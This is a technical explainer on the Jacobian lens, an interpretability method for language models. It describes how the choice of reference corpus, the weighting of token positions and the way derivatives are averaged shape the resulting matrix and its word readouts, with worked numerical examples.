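# How Reference Data Shapes Averaged Jacobians in Language Models

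## Background: derivatives, hidden states and the Jacobian lens

An averaged Jacobian is a matrix that summarises how small changes to an internal state of a language model alter the model's output, on average over a body of text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, use such matrices to translate internal states into words and to find directions for steering a model's behaviour. The best-known example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) of the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers compute it by averaging over a set of texts they choose, called the reference corpus or fitting corpus. A different corpus gives a different matrix, and possibly different words for the same internal state.

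### Hidden states and vocabulary scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Like nearly all current language models it is a transformer, a network that keeps one vector for each token position in the text. This vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer is a hidden state. In the largest version of GPT-2 it has 1,600 entries. At the start it encodes little more than the token at its own position. Each layer then reads the vector and adds an update to it:

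h_ℓ+1 = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer number and F_ℓ is the computation in layer ℓ. Attention, which is part of that computation, also carries information from earlier positions to later ones, but never the reverse.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token. This produces a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The unembedding matrix suits final-layer states. A hidden state from the middle of the network has the same number of entries, but the middle layers may use different coordinates from the last one. In this literature, a "lens" is a rule for turning a middle-layer state into vocabulary scores.

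### Derivatives and Jacobians

The derivative of a function of one number is its slope at a point. At x = 3 the function x² has slope 6, so raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06. A function that takes a vector and returns a vector has one such slope for every pairing of an input entry with an output entry, and the Jacobian is the table of these slopes. Take

f(x, y) = (xy, x + 3y)

The first output, xy, has slope y with respect to x and slope x with respect to y. The second has slopes 1 and 3. At the point x = 2, y = 1, the Jacobian therefore has first row (1, 2) and second row (1, 3). Suppose both inputs rise by 0.1. Multiplying the matrix by (0.1, 0.1) gives predicted rises of 0.3 and 0.4 in the outputs, and the actual rises are 0.31 and 0.4. The prediction is accurate "to first order", meaning that its error shrinks faster than the change in the inputs.

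The top row of this Jacobian depends on the point at which it is evaluated, while the bottom row is constant. At x = −2, y = 1, the slope of xy with respect to y is −2, compared with 2 at x = 2. The average over these two points is 0, as if y had no influence on the first output. Averaging over x = 2 and x = 4 gives 3, even though the function is the same, because the reference points are different. With a language model, the reference points come from the texts in the corpus.

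### From one prompt to an average

The function of interest is the transformer's computation from layer ℓ to the final layer. It takes the hidden state at a source token position t and returns the final-layer state at a target position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The Jacobian of this function is well defined for any single prompt and accurate for small changes, so averaging it over prompts needs a reason.

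Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a concept with the way that prompt uses the concept. To complete their prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model must identify the spider and then recall that it has eight legs. Nudging the hidden state towards "spider" would presumably raise the score of "8" here, because the prompt calls for a leg count. In a prompt about which animal frightened somebody, the same nudge would raise the score of "spider" itself. Averaging over many unrelated prompts should cancel prompt-specific effects like the one on "8" and leave the effect on the concept's own word. This assumes that the uses of a concept vary enough across the corpus for these effects to cancel, which they would not in a corpus of only zoology quizzes.

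The averaged Jacobian for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where E denotes the mean over prompts, over source positions t and over target positions t′ ≥ t. Gurnee and colleagues took it over a thousand prompts resembling the text on which developers first train language models. The result is one square matrix per layer, which for the largest GPT-2 would measure 1,600 by 1,600. The lens applies it to a hidden state:

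lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The lens multiplies the hidden state by the averaged Jacobian J_ℓ, normalises the result, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, and converts the scores to probabilities. Sorting the vocabulary by score gives a ranked list, and people usually inspect the top few entries. The corpus affects this ranking only through J_ℓ, because the hidden state, the normalisation and W_U all belong to the model. So if two lenses for one model rank words differently for the same hidden state, their averaged Jacobians must differ.

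The lens output, J_ℓ h_ℓ, is better understood as a description of the words that a hidden state disposes the model to produce now or later, averaged over contexts, than as a forecast of the final state. A first-order forecast would start from the known output at some reference state and add the Jacobian times the *difference* between the new state and the reference. The lens drops the starting term and multiplies the Jacobian by the whole hidden state rather than by a small change.

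### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The same formula, taken one token at a time, gives directions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the final normalisation as N(z) = Γz / r(z), where Γ is a fixed rescaling of each entry and r(z) is a single positive number that measures the size of z. Dividing by r(z) shrinks or stretches all scores by the same factor and cannot alter their order. The rank of a token w therefore depends only on the inner product of the hidden state with

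d_ℓ(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w

where u_w is the row of W_U that belongs to w, written as a column, and ᵀ marks the transpose. This is the J-lens vector for w. (Gurnee and colleagues leave out Γ and define the vectors as the rows of W_U J_ℓ.) The further a hidden state extends along the vector, the higher w scores. Experimenters can also add the vector to a hidden state, or remove it, and observe whether the output moves as the lens would suggest.

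Each vocabulary token has one J-lens vector, so there are far more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. They typically span the whole space, which means any hidden state can be written as a combination of them in infinitely many ways, and saying that a state "consists of" J-lens vectors would be uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues allow only combinations that use a small number k of vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of points that these sparse nonnegative combinations can reach. It is not a linear subspace. The nonnegative combinations of two vectors fill only the wedge between them, and the J-space is a union of many such wedges, each with up to k dimensions. A search algorithm approximates the part of a hidden state that lies in the J-space. This part typically accounts for a small fraction of the variance of the model's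 states, at most 10% at any layer. Because the J-space is built from J-lens vectors, any effect the corpus has on those vectors carries over to it.

### One readout, layer by layer

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" enters the top of the lens's list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 the list shifts to body parts, with "legs" and "claws". "Spiders" does not occur in the prompt and would be an odd continuation after "has", but it fits the intermediate step of identifying the animal.

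Such a list does not establish that the model uses anything corresponding to "spiders", though a reader who knows the answer will find it persuasive, perhaps too persuasive. Establishing this requires an intervention. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own spider prompt, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also report that the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Many users will never compute a lens themselves, because Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made ones for 36 models. Anyone who downloads one also inherits the choice of corpus used to compute it.

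### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the oldest and simplest of these readouts. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to a middle-layer state, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. This is partly justified because each layer adds an update to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. The final state therefore equals the current state plus all later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. On the Gemma prompt it produces "been", "not" and "a" in the lower of the layers shown, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on several model families. On BLOOM, for instance, its top token was often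 the input token in more than half of the layers. Unlike the J-lens, the logit lens uses no corpus, so nobody can bias it by choosing texts.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. For each layer they train a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ, and apply the logit lens to A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ. Training minimises the mismatch between the resulting probabilities and the model's final ones. The tuned lens therefore also depends on a body of text, but because it is trained to match the final output, it can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with that output, whether or not the model's later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt that leads through "color" and "Mars" to "red". The J-lens showed all three in order. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks, while the logit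 lens gave uninterpretable fragments until 58%. However, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the J-lens predicted it worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this weaker prediction in the J-lens's favour, because they want to find intermediate steps.

That defence does not cover every unfavourable result. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that on GPT-2 the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, often thousands of places down the list. Gurnee and colleagues give reason to expect a poor score at predicting answers, but the J-lens also did worse on a second task, chosen because the theory behind the lens favours it there. The post fitted the lens on 30 sequences, and refitting it on 150 changed little. A shortage of data is a doubtful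 explanation, because on Sonnet 4.5 ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both rival methods at finding intermediate steps. The advantage seen on Claude models may not extend to every transformer.

### An earlier average, over one relation

Averaging Jacobians over chosen examples predates the J-lens by three years. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from a subject such as Miles Davis to an object such as "trumpet". They took eight examples of one relation (here, "plays the instrument"), computed the Jacobian from the subject's hidden state to the final state that yields the object, and averaged the eight matrices. Together with an averaged constant term and a scaling factor, this gave a linear map for that relation. For 48% of the 47 relations they tested, the map reproduced the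 model's answers for most subjects. For other relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, it did not. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later found that for relations between word forms, the mean Jacobian does nearly as well without the constant term.

The J-lens is computed in almost the same way. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences: the J-lens uses many diverse prompts instead of one relation's template, uses many target positions instead of one, and has no constant term. So what researchers average over largely determines whether an average of derivatives can serve as a map for one relation, such as "plays the instrument", or as a general dictionary of what a model might say.

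Rohweder and colleagues also built a lens that averages over entities of one type, such as persons. One version subtracts each reference entity's hidden state from the subject's before applying the Jacobian. For a French subject, this version promotes "French" when the reference person is Spanish but demotes it when the reference person is French. A version without the subtraction did not degrade in this way, so the sensitivity came from the reference states, not the averaged Jacobians. The J-lens does not subtract reference states, so this result does not carry over to it directly.

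### Three open questions

The average depends on the corpus, which is a free choice. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that a lens computed from English text and one computed from Chinese text indicate different languages for the same hidden state. Any such difference has to be separated from the ordinary variation between lenses computed from two samples of similar text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a mean of Jacobians need not behave like any of the matrices averaged, just as the slope of 0 in the example above matched neither 2 nor −2. The average may also include derivatives that are not worth keeping. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) observe in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens weights all source positions equally, although some contribute very noisy derivatives.

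A direction from the averaged Jacobian may not predict what an intervention will do. A derivative describes the effect of small changes near the state where it is computed, but an experimenter who adds a J-lens vector to a hidden state often makes a large change, on a single prompt that was not in the corpus.

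## How the average is computed and where the corpus enters

The formula for J_ℓ takes a mean over prompts, source positions and target positions, but it doesn't specify how these means are nested. The nesting determines how much weight each piece of the corpus gets. Gurnee and colleagues specify it in the pseudocode they published with the method.

### From one prompt to one matrix

The program first runs a forward pass on one prompt from the corpus and stores the hidden state at every layer and token position. It then runs backward passes. A backward pass, the algorithm developers use to train neural networks, starts from one number at the end of the network and works back to the beginning, computing the derivative of that number with respect to every value along the way. Here the number is entry i of the final-layer state, summed over all positions in the prompt, so one backward pass gives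 the derivative of this sum with respect to the hidden state at every layer and source position. Because a later position cannot influence an earlier one, only target positions t′ at or after the source position t contribute to the derivative.

The program then averages these derivatives over the source positions, which gives row i of the prompt's matrix. It repeats the backward pass for each entry of the final state until it has every row, moves on to the next prompt, and at the end takes the mean of the prompts' matrices. Write D_t′,t for the Jacobian from source t to target t′, T_p for the number of positions in prompt p, and N for the number of prompts. Then

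J_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_p (1/T_p) Σ_t Σ_t′≥t D_t′,t

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give the same expression for Anthropic's released code and point out that the code does not divide the sum over targets. Calling J_ℓ an average is therefore a little loose, because it averages over prompts and sources but sums each source's effects over all targets.

Adding up the targets before differentiating avoids a separate backward pass for each target, which would multiply the computation by the length of the prompt. The remaining computation is still considerable. The largest GPT-2 needs 1,600 rows per prompt, one for each entry of its final state, so the default corpus of 1,000 pretraining-like sequences, each 128 tokens long, takes 1.6 million rows. However, the documentation of Anthropic's code calls about 100 sequences usable. For a much larger model with 6,144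 entries, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports 96 backward passes per prompt, each handling 64 rows at once. One prompt took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 processors. Two such machines split 250 prompts and took 18.6 hours each. At that rate, one machine would need about six days for the full 1,000.

To reduce this computation, *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses eight backward passes per prompt instead of one per row. Each pass starts from a weighted combination of all the output entries, and the method estimates the matrix from the results. It also counts only same-position targets by default and uses 100 passages of Wikipedia text. The result is called the Jacobian lens, but it estimates an average over a different set of position pairs.

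The model's weights stay fixed, so the corpus affects the average only through the text it supplies as input. The tokens up to the source position determine the hidden state at which the derivative is taken, and the tokens after it determine the states through which the effect travels to later targets. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses ready-made lenses to study AI agents, states explicitly that the derivatives hold the token sequence fixed. For example, if a corpus text reads "She paid the cheque in at the bank and went home", nudging the hidden state at "bank" towards "river" might have led the model to write a different continuation. The derivative records only how the predictions shift along the existing sentence. The "future outputs" in the description of the lens are therefore predictions along the corpus text, not a continuation written by the model.

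Anthropic's code does not include a corpus, so users must supply their own. Many use WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. Wang and Reid used 1,000 prompts from it, and the Inkling lens was computed from 250. Lenses for open models may therefore be averaged over a different kind of text than Anthropic's own, even when they follow Anthropic's method exactly.

### What each pair of positions weighs

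In a prompt of three tokens, the first source has three targets, the second has two and the third has one, so the double sum contains six Jacobians. The program divides the sum by three, the number of sources, so each Jacobian has weight 1/3. In general, every source–target pair in a prompt of T tokens has weight 1/T. There are T(T+1)/2 pairs, and T of them join a position to itself, so same-position pairs make up 2/(T+1) of the total, or 1.55% at 128 tokens and 0.05% at 4,096.

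Because the average weights every pair equally, it gives more weight to source states near the start of a text, where the model has seen little context. In a sequence of 128 tokens, the first position is the source in 128 pairs and the last in only one. The first quarter of the sequence supplies 44% of all pairs, and the last quarter 6%. The released code slightly reduces this imbalance by leaving out the first 16 positions and the last one, both as sources and as targets. Under Wang and Reid's indexing, this leaves 111 positions in a 128-token prompt and raises the share of same-position pairs to 1.79%.

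Lags are also unevenly represented, with T − τ pairs at lag τ. At T = 128, there are 127 pairs with lag 1 and one with lag 127. The mean lag is (T − 1)/3, or about 42 tokens. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues assumes slightly different weights: equal weight for every lag from 1 to a maximum H, and none for same-position pairs. Their results on which directions survive averaging apply to the actual estimator only to the extent that this difference doesn't affect them.

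The weights 1/T add up to (T+1)/2 rather than 1, so at 128 tokens the matrix is 64.5 times as large as a plain mean over pairs. This doesn't affect readouts, because the lens's normalisation step removes any common factor. It affects interventions only if the experimenter adds J-lens vectors at their raw length. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), for example, first rescales each vector to length 1, which removes the factor.

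Other ways of nesting the means do change the relative weights. *REVEAL* warns against replacing the sum over targets by a uniform mean over position pairs, on the ground that this generally reweights the sources. If all prompts have the same length and the same valid positions, the warning is unnecessary: the two versions then differ only by the common factor. It becomes important when lengths vary. Compare a prompt of 512 tokens with one of 128 under three rules that would all pass for "the average over prompts and positions":

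| Rule | Same-position share at 128 tokens | Total weight of a 512-token prompt relative to a 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over targets, mean over sources, mean over prompts (reference code) | 1.55% | 4.0 |
| Mean over all pairs in the corpus, pooled | 1.55% | 15.9 |
| Mean over targets, then over sources, then over prompts | 4.2% | 1.0 |

The reference code weights every prompt equally in the final mean, but a long prompt still counts for more than a short one, roughly in proportion to its length, because each source in it has more targets to add up. In a corpus of short chat messages and long legal opinions, the opinions will tend to affect the average more than their share of the prompts would suggest. The default recipe cuts every text to 128 tokens, which avoids the problem among texts at least that long.

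### Sequence length and the decay of effects

The number of pairs of each kind doesn't determine how much that kind contributes to the sum, because the derivatives differ in size. In *J-space, open models*, Elie Bakouch measured these sizes by computing a separate averaged Jacobian for each of several lags in six open models, from 250 prompts each. He used the overall size of the resulting token vectors to measure the strength of the effect. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter as strong as the effect at the same position, and 3–6% as strong in the deepest layers.

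These figures change the picture that the pair counts suggest. Suppose that the effect on every later position is 5% of the same-position effect, with no further decay. In a 128-token sequence the 128 same-position pairs then contribute 128 units and the other 8,128 pairs contribute 406. Same-position pairs would make up 24% of the summed sizes while being 1.55% of the pairs. With further decay their part would be larger still. (Sizes are not the whole story, since Jacobians that point in different directions partly cancel when added.)

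How quickly the effect fades after the first token is harder to measure, and the length of the reference texts distorted the result. With 128-token sequences, Bakouch found that in the middle layers of one Qwen model the effect at lag 96 was still 0.56 of the effect at lag 12. This looked like a plateau, which would have fit the idea that middle layers retain concepts for a long time. But in a 128-token window, a source with a target 96 tokens later must be among the first 32 positions. If early positions behave unusually, they skew the measurements at long lags.

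Bakouch therefore repeated the measurement on two models with sequences of 4,096 tokens. The ratio in the Qwen model fell to 0.26. Beyond the old window's edge, the effect declined as a power of the distance in every layer, with no plateau out to about 1,500 tokens. Effects from early layers still faded most slowly and those from the last layers fastest, with middle layers in between. To limit computation, the longer runs used fewer prompts (112 and 200) and only 160 target positions per prompt. This probably did little damage, since the matrices, when recombined across lags, correlated with the standard fits at 0.996 and 0.987.

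A larger reservation is that, by his own account, Bakouch is not an expert in the field, and an AI agent helped devise the experiments, ran them almost autonomously, and wrote the article. The correction from 0.56 to 0.26 has a clear mechanism and is easy to believe in outline, but someone else should repeat the experiments to check the exact numbers.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) offer partial support in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They measured how strongly a model's predictions depend on earlier input tokens, using derivatives with respect to the input instead of a middle layer. This dependence also followed a power law, falling with distance to the power of about one half to two thirds, and more slowly in larger models. Between a fifth and a third of the dependence was on tokens more than 512 positions back.

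This slow decay matters because the estimator sums over targets. If the effect at lag τ is proportional to τ^(−α) with α below 1, the summed effect of a typical source keeps growing with the window length T, roughly as T^(1−α). With the exponents of Maiorca and colleagues, lengthening the window 32-fold, from 128 to 4,096 tokens, would multiply the summed later effects by about three to six. Some two thirds to three quarters of that sum would then come from lags that a 128-token corpus does not contain. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they use an exponent measured at the input and ignore cancellation. Even so, sequence length matters separately from the choice of text, since a lens fitted on the first 128 tokens of some articles averages over different positions and lags than one fitted on the full articles. The default recipe also includes no hidden state with more than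 127 tokens before it, although people often want to read states deep inside a long conversation.

### Which derivative, and which kind of average

The corpus is one of several choices that determine the matrix. Gurnee and colleagues varied some of the others on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their results help show how much the corpus matters by comparison. They scored each version of the lens on recovery and causal effect. To measure recovery, they used prompts on which the model must work out a known intermediate concept, and checked whether that concept appeared among the lens's top k words at any layer, for a range of values of k. To measure causal effect, they removed the concept's J-lens vector from the hidden state and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

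In the formula and the pseudocode, the derivative ends at the final layer, but the lens that Gurnee and colleagues used for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the penultimate one. They noticed that including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the word lists, and they suspect that this layer mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and carries little meaning. In the comparison, using the penultimate layer as the target together with the mean slightly improved recovery.

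A nudge to a hidden state can change both what information later positions receive from it and which positions they attend to. One option is to freeze attention, which blocks the second route by setting the derivatives through the attention pattern to zero. This could increase the causal effect. The two improvements came from different changes, one for reading and one for intervening, and neither was large. The lens still depends on the corpus when attention is frozen, because the reference text produced the frozen pattern.

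Gurnee and colleagues also tried restricting the target positions. Using only the source's own position makes the lens more like the logit lens, while using only later positions isolates what a state passes on. They also replaced the mean with the entrywise median, because the Jacobians of single positions and prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning a few are far larger than the rest. They describe the results as fairly consistent across all these versions.

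The choice of targets mattered more in an open model. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B on 200 examples from WikiText and counted the combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept reached the top ten. The full average scored 18.7, the same-position average 17.1, and the average without same-position pairs 15.0. On a second measure, the number of final layers over which the lens already gives the correct next token, the scores were 0.94, 1.00 and 0.63. Removing the same-position pairs, a small minority of the total, therefore lowered the concept score by a fifth and the next-token score by a third. This fits the large same-position effects that Bakouch measured. The concept score halved on arithmetic prompts, from 12.8 to 6.2, but did not fall on prompts with several reasoning steps.

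The two results need not conflict. Gurnee and colleagues count a concept as recovered if it appears at at least one layer, so a version of the lens that shows it at three layers scores the same as one that shows it at twenty. Yan and colleagues' count would reflect that difference. The two groups also used different models, and a lens that is robust on Sonnet 4.5 may not be robust on a model with 8 billion parameters.

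One could also average the derivatives of the token scores instead of those of the final state. *REVEAL* notes that the two averages differ because the final normalisation lies between the state and the scores, and its derivative depends on the context. Suppose a nudge changes the final state by the same amount in two contexts, but the final state is ten times as large in the second. Because normalisation divides by the state's size, the token scores in the second context move only about a tenth as much. An average over score derivatives would therefore give the second context less weight, whereas the J-lens counts both in full. So even with a fixed corpus, there is no single natural way to weight the texts.

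### Mixing kinds of text

Because the last step is a plain mean over prompts, the effect of the corpus's composition takes a simple form. Let the corpus contain several kinds of text, with n_k prompts of kind k out of N in total. Sort the sum over prompts by kind, and multiply and divide each part by n_k. The part for kind k is then n_k/N times the mean matrix of that kind alone. With π_k = n_k/N for the share of kind k and J_k for its own averaged Jacobian,

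J = Σ_k π_k J_k

People who fit lenses use this identity when they divide the work. The Inkling lens is the mean of two half-lenses, weighted by their numbers of prompts, and Wang and Reid merged four parts of 250 prompts for one of their models. Anyone who keeps a separate average for each kind of text can later compute the lens for any mixture of them without running another backward pass.

The identity also lets us calculate how far a change in composition moves the lens. If a corpus contains Wikipedia and code, and a tenth of all its prompts are changed from Wikipedia to code, the matrix changes by exactly a tenth of J_code − J_wiki. The J-lens vectors and the scores for a given hidden state, before normalisation, also change linearly, because they are fixed linear functions of the matrix. How much the average Jacobians for two kinds of prompt differ has to be measured.

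The ranking of words can flip as the share of code in the corpus changes. For example, for one hidden state, the Wikipedia lens might give the word "school" a score of 5 and the word "def", which opens a function in the programming language Python, a score of 2, while the code lens gives "school" 1 and "def" 7. With 10% code, the mixed scores are 4.6 for "school" and 2.5 for "def", so "school" leads. With 40% code, they are 3.4 and 4.0, so "def" leads. The lead of "school" is 3 − 9π, where π is the share of code, so the order changes when π passes one third. A reader who sees only the ranked list would not notice the lead shrinking as the share rises from 0 to 30%.

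The turning point in this example is a third rather than a half because the code lens separates the two words by 6 points and the Wikipedia lens by only 3. A kind of text with larger derivatives has more influence than its share of the corpus suggests. Prompt length also affects this influence. If the code prompts are longer, J_code sums over more targets, which by itself tends to make it larger. The shares π_k are fractions of prompts, not tokens, but a description such as "10% code" can mean either.

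Similar reasoning applies to the different kinds of source position within a prompt. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adapts the lens to models that read images as well as text. A prompt for such a model might contain 576 tokens for the image, 40 for the question and answer, and 24 for formatting. The ordinary recipe takes a plain mean over sources, which would give the image 90% of the weight. The adapted lens averages within each of the three categories first, then balances the categories by design rather than by token count. It counts only text positions as targets.

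The mixture formula holds only for the mean. Suppose a matrix entry is 0 in every Wikipedia prompt and 1 in every code prompt. The mean of that entry equals the share of code prompts in the corpus, while the median stays at 0 until code makes up half of the corpus and then jumps to 1. Using the median therefore protects the lens from a few outlier prompts, but it can also remove all influence of a kind of text that makes up a minority of the corpus.

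## What averaging keeps and what it cancels

A mean can be close to zero because every number in it is small, or because large positive and negative numbers cancel. Likewise, if an averaged Jacobian shows almost no effect for a direction in the residual stream, that direction may have little effect in any text, or it may have strong effects that differ between texts and cancel. In October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues published a formula that distinguishes these cases and shows how the corpus affects the average.

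### Three factors

Let v be a unit vector in the residual stream at some layer. Let c be a context, meaning a prompt together with a source position in it, and let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from that position to the final-layer state τ tokens later. The response to v is K(c, τ)v, the first-order change in the later state per unit of change along v.

Taking the length of every response and then averaging leaves no room for cancellation. The result is the magnitude of the direction,

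a(v) = E_c,τ ‖K(c, τ)v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose someone instead averages the responses over lags within each context, and takes lengths only afterwards. Responses that point in opposite directions at different lags now cancel. The fraction that remains is the lag coherence,

ρ_τ(v) = E_c ‖E_τ K(c, τ)v‖ / a(v)

Averaging over contexts as well, before taking the length, allows responses to cancel between contexts too. The fraction that survives this further step is the context coherence,

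ρ_c(v) = ‖E_c,τ K(c, τ)v‖ / E_c ‖E_τ K(c, τ)v‖

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because the mean of several vectors is never longer than the mean of their lengths. The numerator of the last fraction is ‖Jv‖, the length of the averaged Jacobian's response to v. When the three quantities are multiplied together, the intermediate terms drop out:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

For an example with invented numbers, suppose v represents "December" and the output of interest is the score of the word "snow". The corpus has two contexts, one from a text set in Norway and one from a text set in Australia, and the average covers two lags.

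| Context | Effect at lag 1 | Effect at lag 2 | Mean over lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The four effects have sizes 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the magnitude is 2. The means over lags, 2 and −1, have an average size of 1.5, so the lag coherence is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The overall mean is 0.5, so the context coherence is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Multiplying 2 by 0.75 and by one third gives 0.5, the overall mean.

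Averaging has removed three quarters of the effect. The order of averaging determines how much of that loss counts as disagreement between lags and how much as disagreement between contexts. Averaging the same table over contexts first gives 2 at lag 1 and −1 at lag 2, and the two coherences swap values. Ostrow and colleagues always average over lags first.

The identity is purely arithmetic, so it also holds for the weights in Anthropic's code if all three averages use them, but the values of the factors would change. Anthropic's code includes same-position pairs, for which the residual stream carries a nudge directly to the final layer in every context. That part of the response should be highly coherent, so a lens that includes it probably has higher context coherence than one that covers only later positions.

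The formula also determines which directions dominate the matrix. A matrix's first singular value is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Each later singular value is the largest such factor among vectors perpendicular to those that gave the earlier values, and the full list is the matrix's spectrum. The first singular value of J is therefore the largest product of magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence for any direction.

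Every token's J-lens vector is a mixture of these ranked directions. Leaving aside the final rescaling Γ,

d(w) = Σ_i σ_i (q_i · u_w) v_i

where σ_i is the i-th singular value, v_i the direction it belongs to, q_i the output direction to which J sends v_i, and u_w the unembedding row of token w. If the effects of v_i cancel across the corpus, σ_i is close to zero, and v_i contributes almost nothing to the J-lens vector of any word, however strongly it acts in single prompts.

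Magnitude combines growth over layers with persistence over tokens. Ostrow and colleagues relate it to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a small disturbance grows in a dynamical system. Here, layers take the place of time, so an effect that doubles over 20 layers has an exponent of (log 2)/20, about 0.035 per layer.

Lag coherence should be high for a document's topic, which influences later words in much the same way for a long stretch, and low for word type, which changes from one token to the next. Averaging over lags therefore keeps slow effects and cancels oscillating ones (other lenses can be tuned to other frequencies). Ostrow and colleagues, who define these lenses, use this filtering to explain why the lens listed what Gurnee and colleagues had told Claude to concentrate on during another task. In one example from *J-Space*, Claude copied an unrelated sentence while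 concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange" and "lemon". The explanation is plausible but goes beyond the formula, because lag coherence concerns how one nudge affects many later positions, whereas the citrus experiment shows a concept present in the hidden states during an unrelated task.

### The corpus decides how much cancels

In the table, the mean effect over lags is +2 in Norwegian contexts (type A) and −1 in Australian ones (type B). If a share p of the contexts is type A and the rest are type B, the averaged effect is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and the mean size of the effects is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The context coherence is therefore |3p − 1|/(1 + p).

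| Share p of type A | Averaged effect | Context coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.7 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.33 |

With 90% Norwegian texts, the average is close to the effect in Norwegian texts alone. With 50%, it is a quarter of that effect. At one third, the direction vanishes from the average, although it changes the score of "snow" in every context. At 20%, the sign has reversed, and the lens would move "snow" down the list for a state that makes the word more likely in Norwegian text. Coherence measures how much the contexts agree, regardless of the sign of the average. It is one third at both 50% and 20%, so checking it alone would not reveal the reversal.

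Every row uses the same model, which fixes the effects at +2 and −1, while the corpus fixes p. Context coherence therefore depends on both the model and the corpus, and a claim that some direction "is context-coherent in Qwen" is incomplete without specifying the texts. Coherence can also be low even when the effects agree perfectly within each kind of text. For example, a corpus set entirely in Norway and one set entirely in Australia would each give a coherence of 1.

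This complicates the argument for averaging. Gurnee and colleagues want prompt-specific effects to cancel, such as the effect of "spider" on "8" in a question about legs. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model must process many concepts differently. Few people would object if a general dictionary of the model's words left that out. But averaging also removes the difference between Norway and Australia, which is a regular feature of how the model uses "December". Whether a cancelled effect counts as noise depends on what the reader wants to learn.

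### Responses that point in unrelated directions

In the snow example, all effects lie on one line, so any two point in either the same direction or opposite directions. But the final-layer state has thousands of dimensions, so responses to the same nudge in two contexts may be unrelated. Averaging also shrinks unrelated responses, and Ostrow and colleagues derive a bound on what is left.

They split each context's lag-averaged Jacobian into a shared part S, identical in all contexts, and a context-specific remainder R_c. The averaged Jacobian is then J = S + E_c R_c. For two independently chosen contexts c and c′,

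‖(E_c R_c)v‖² = E_c,c′ ⟨R_c v, R_c′ v⟩

The right-hand side is the mean overlap (inner product) between the responses to v in two contexts. Write the size of a matrix, its first singular value, as ‖·‖ too. Suppose that for every v the mean absolute overlap is at most η times the mean squared size of the remainders, for some η below 1, and that this mean squared size is no more than M², where M is the size of S. Then

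‖E_c R_c‖² ≤ η E_c‖R_c‖² ≤ η M²

so the averaged remainder is at most √η times as large as the shared part.

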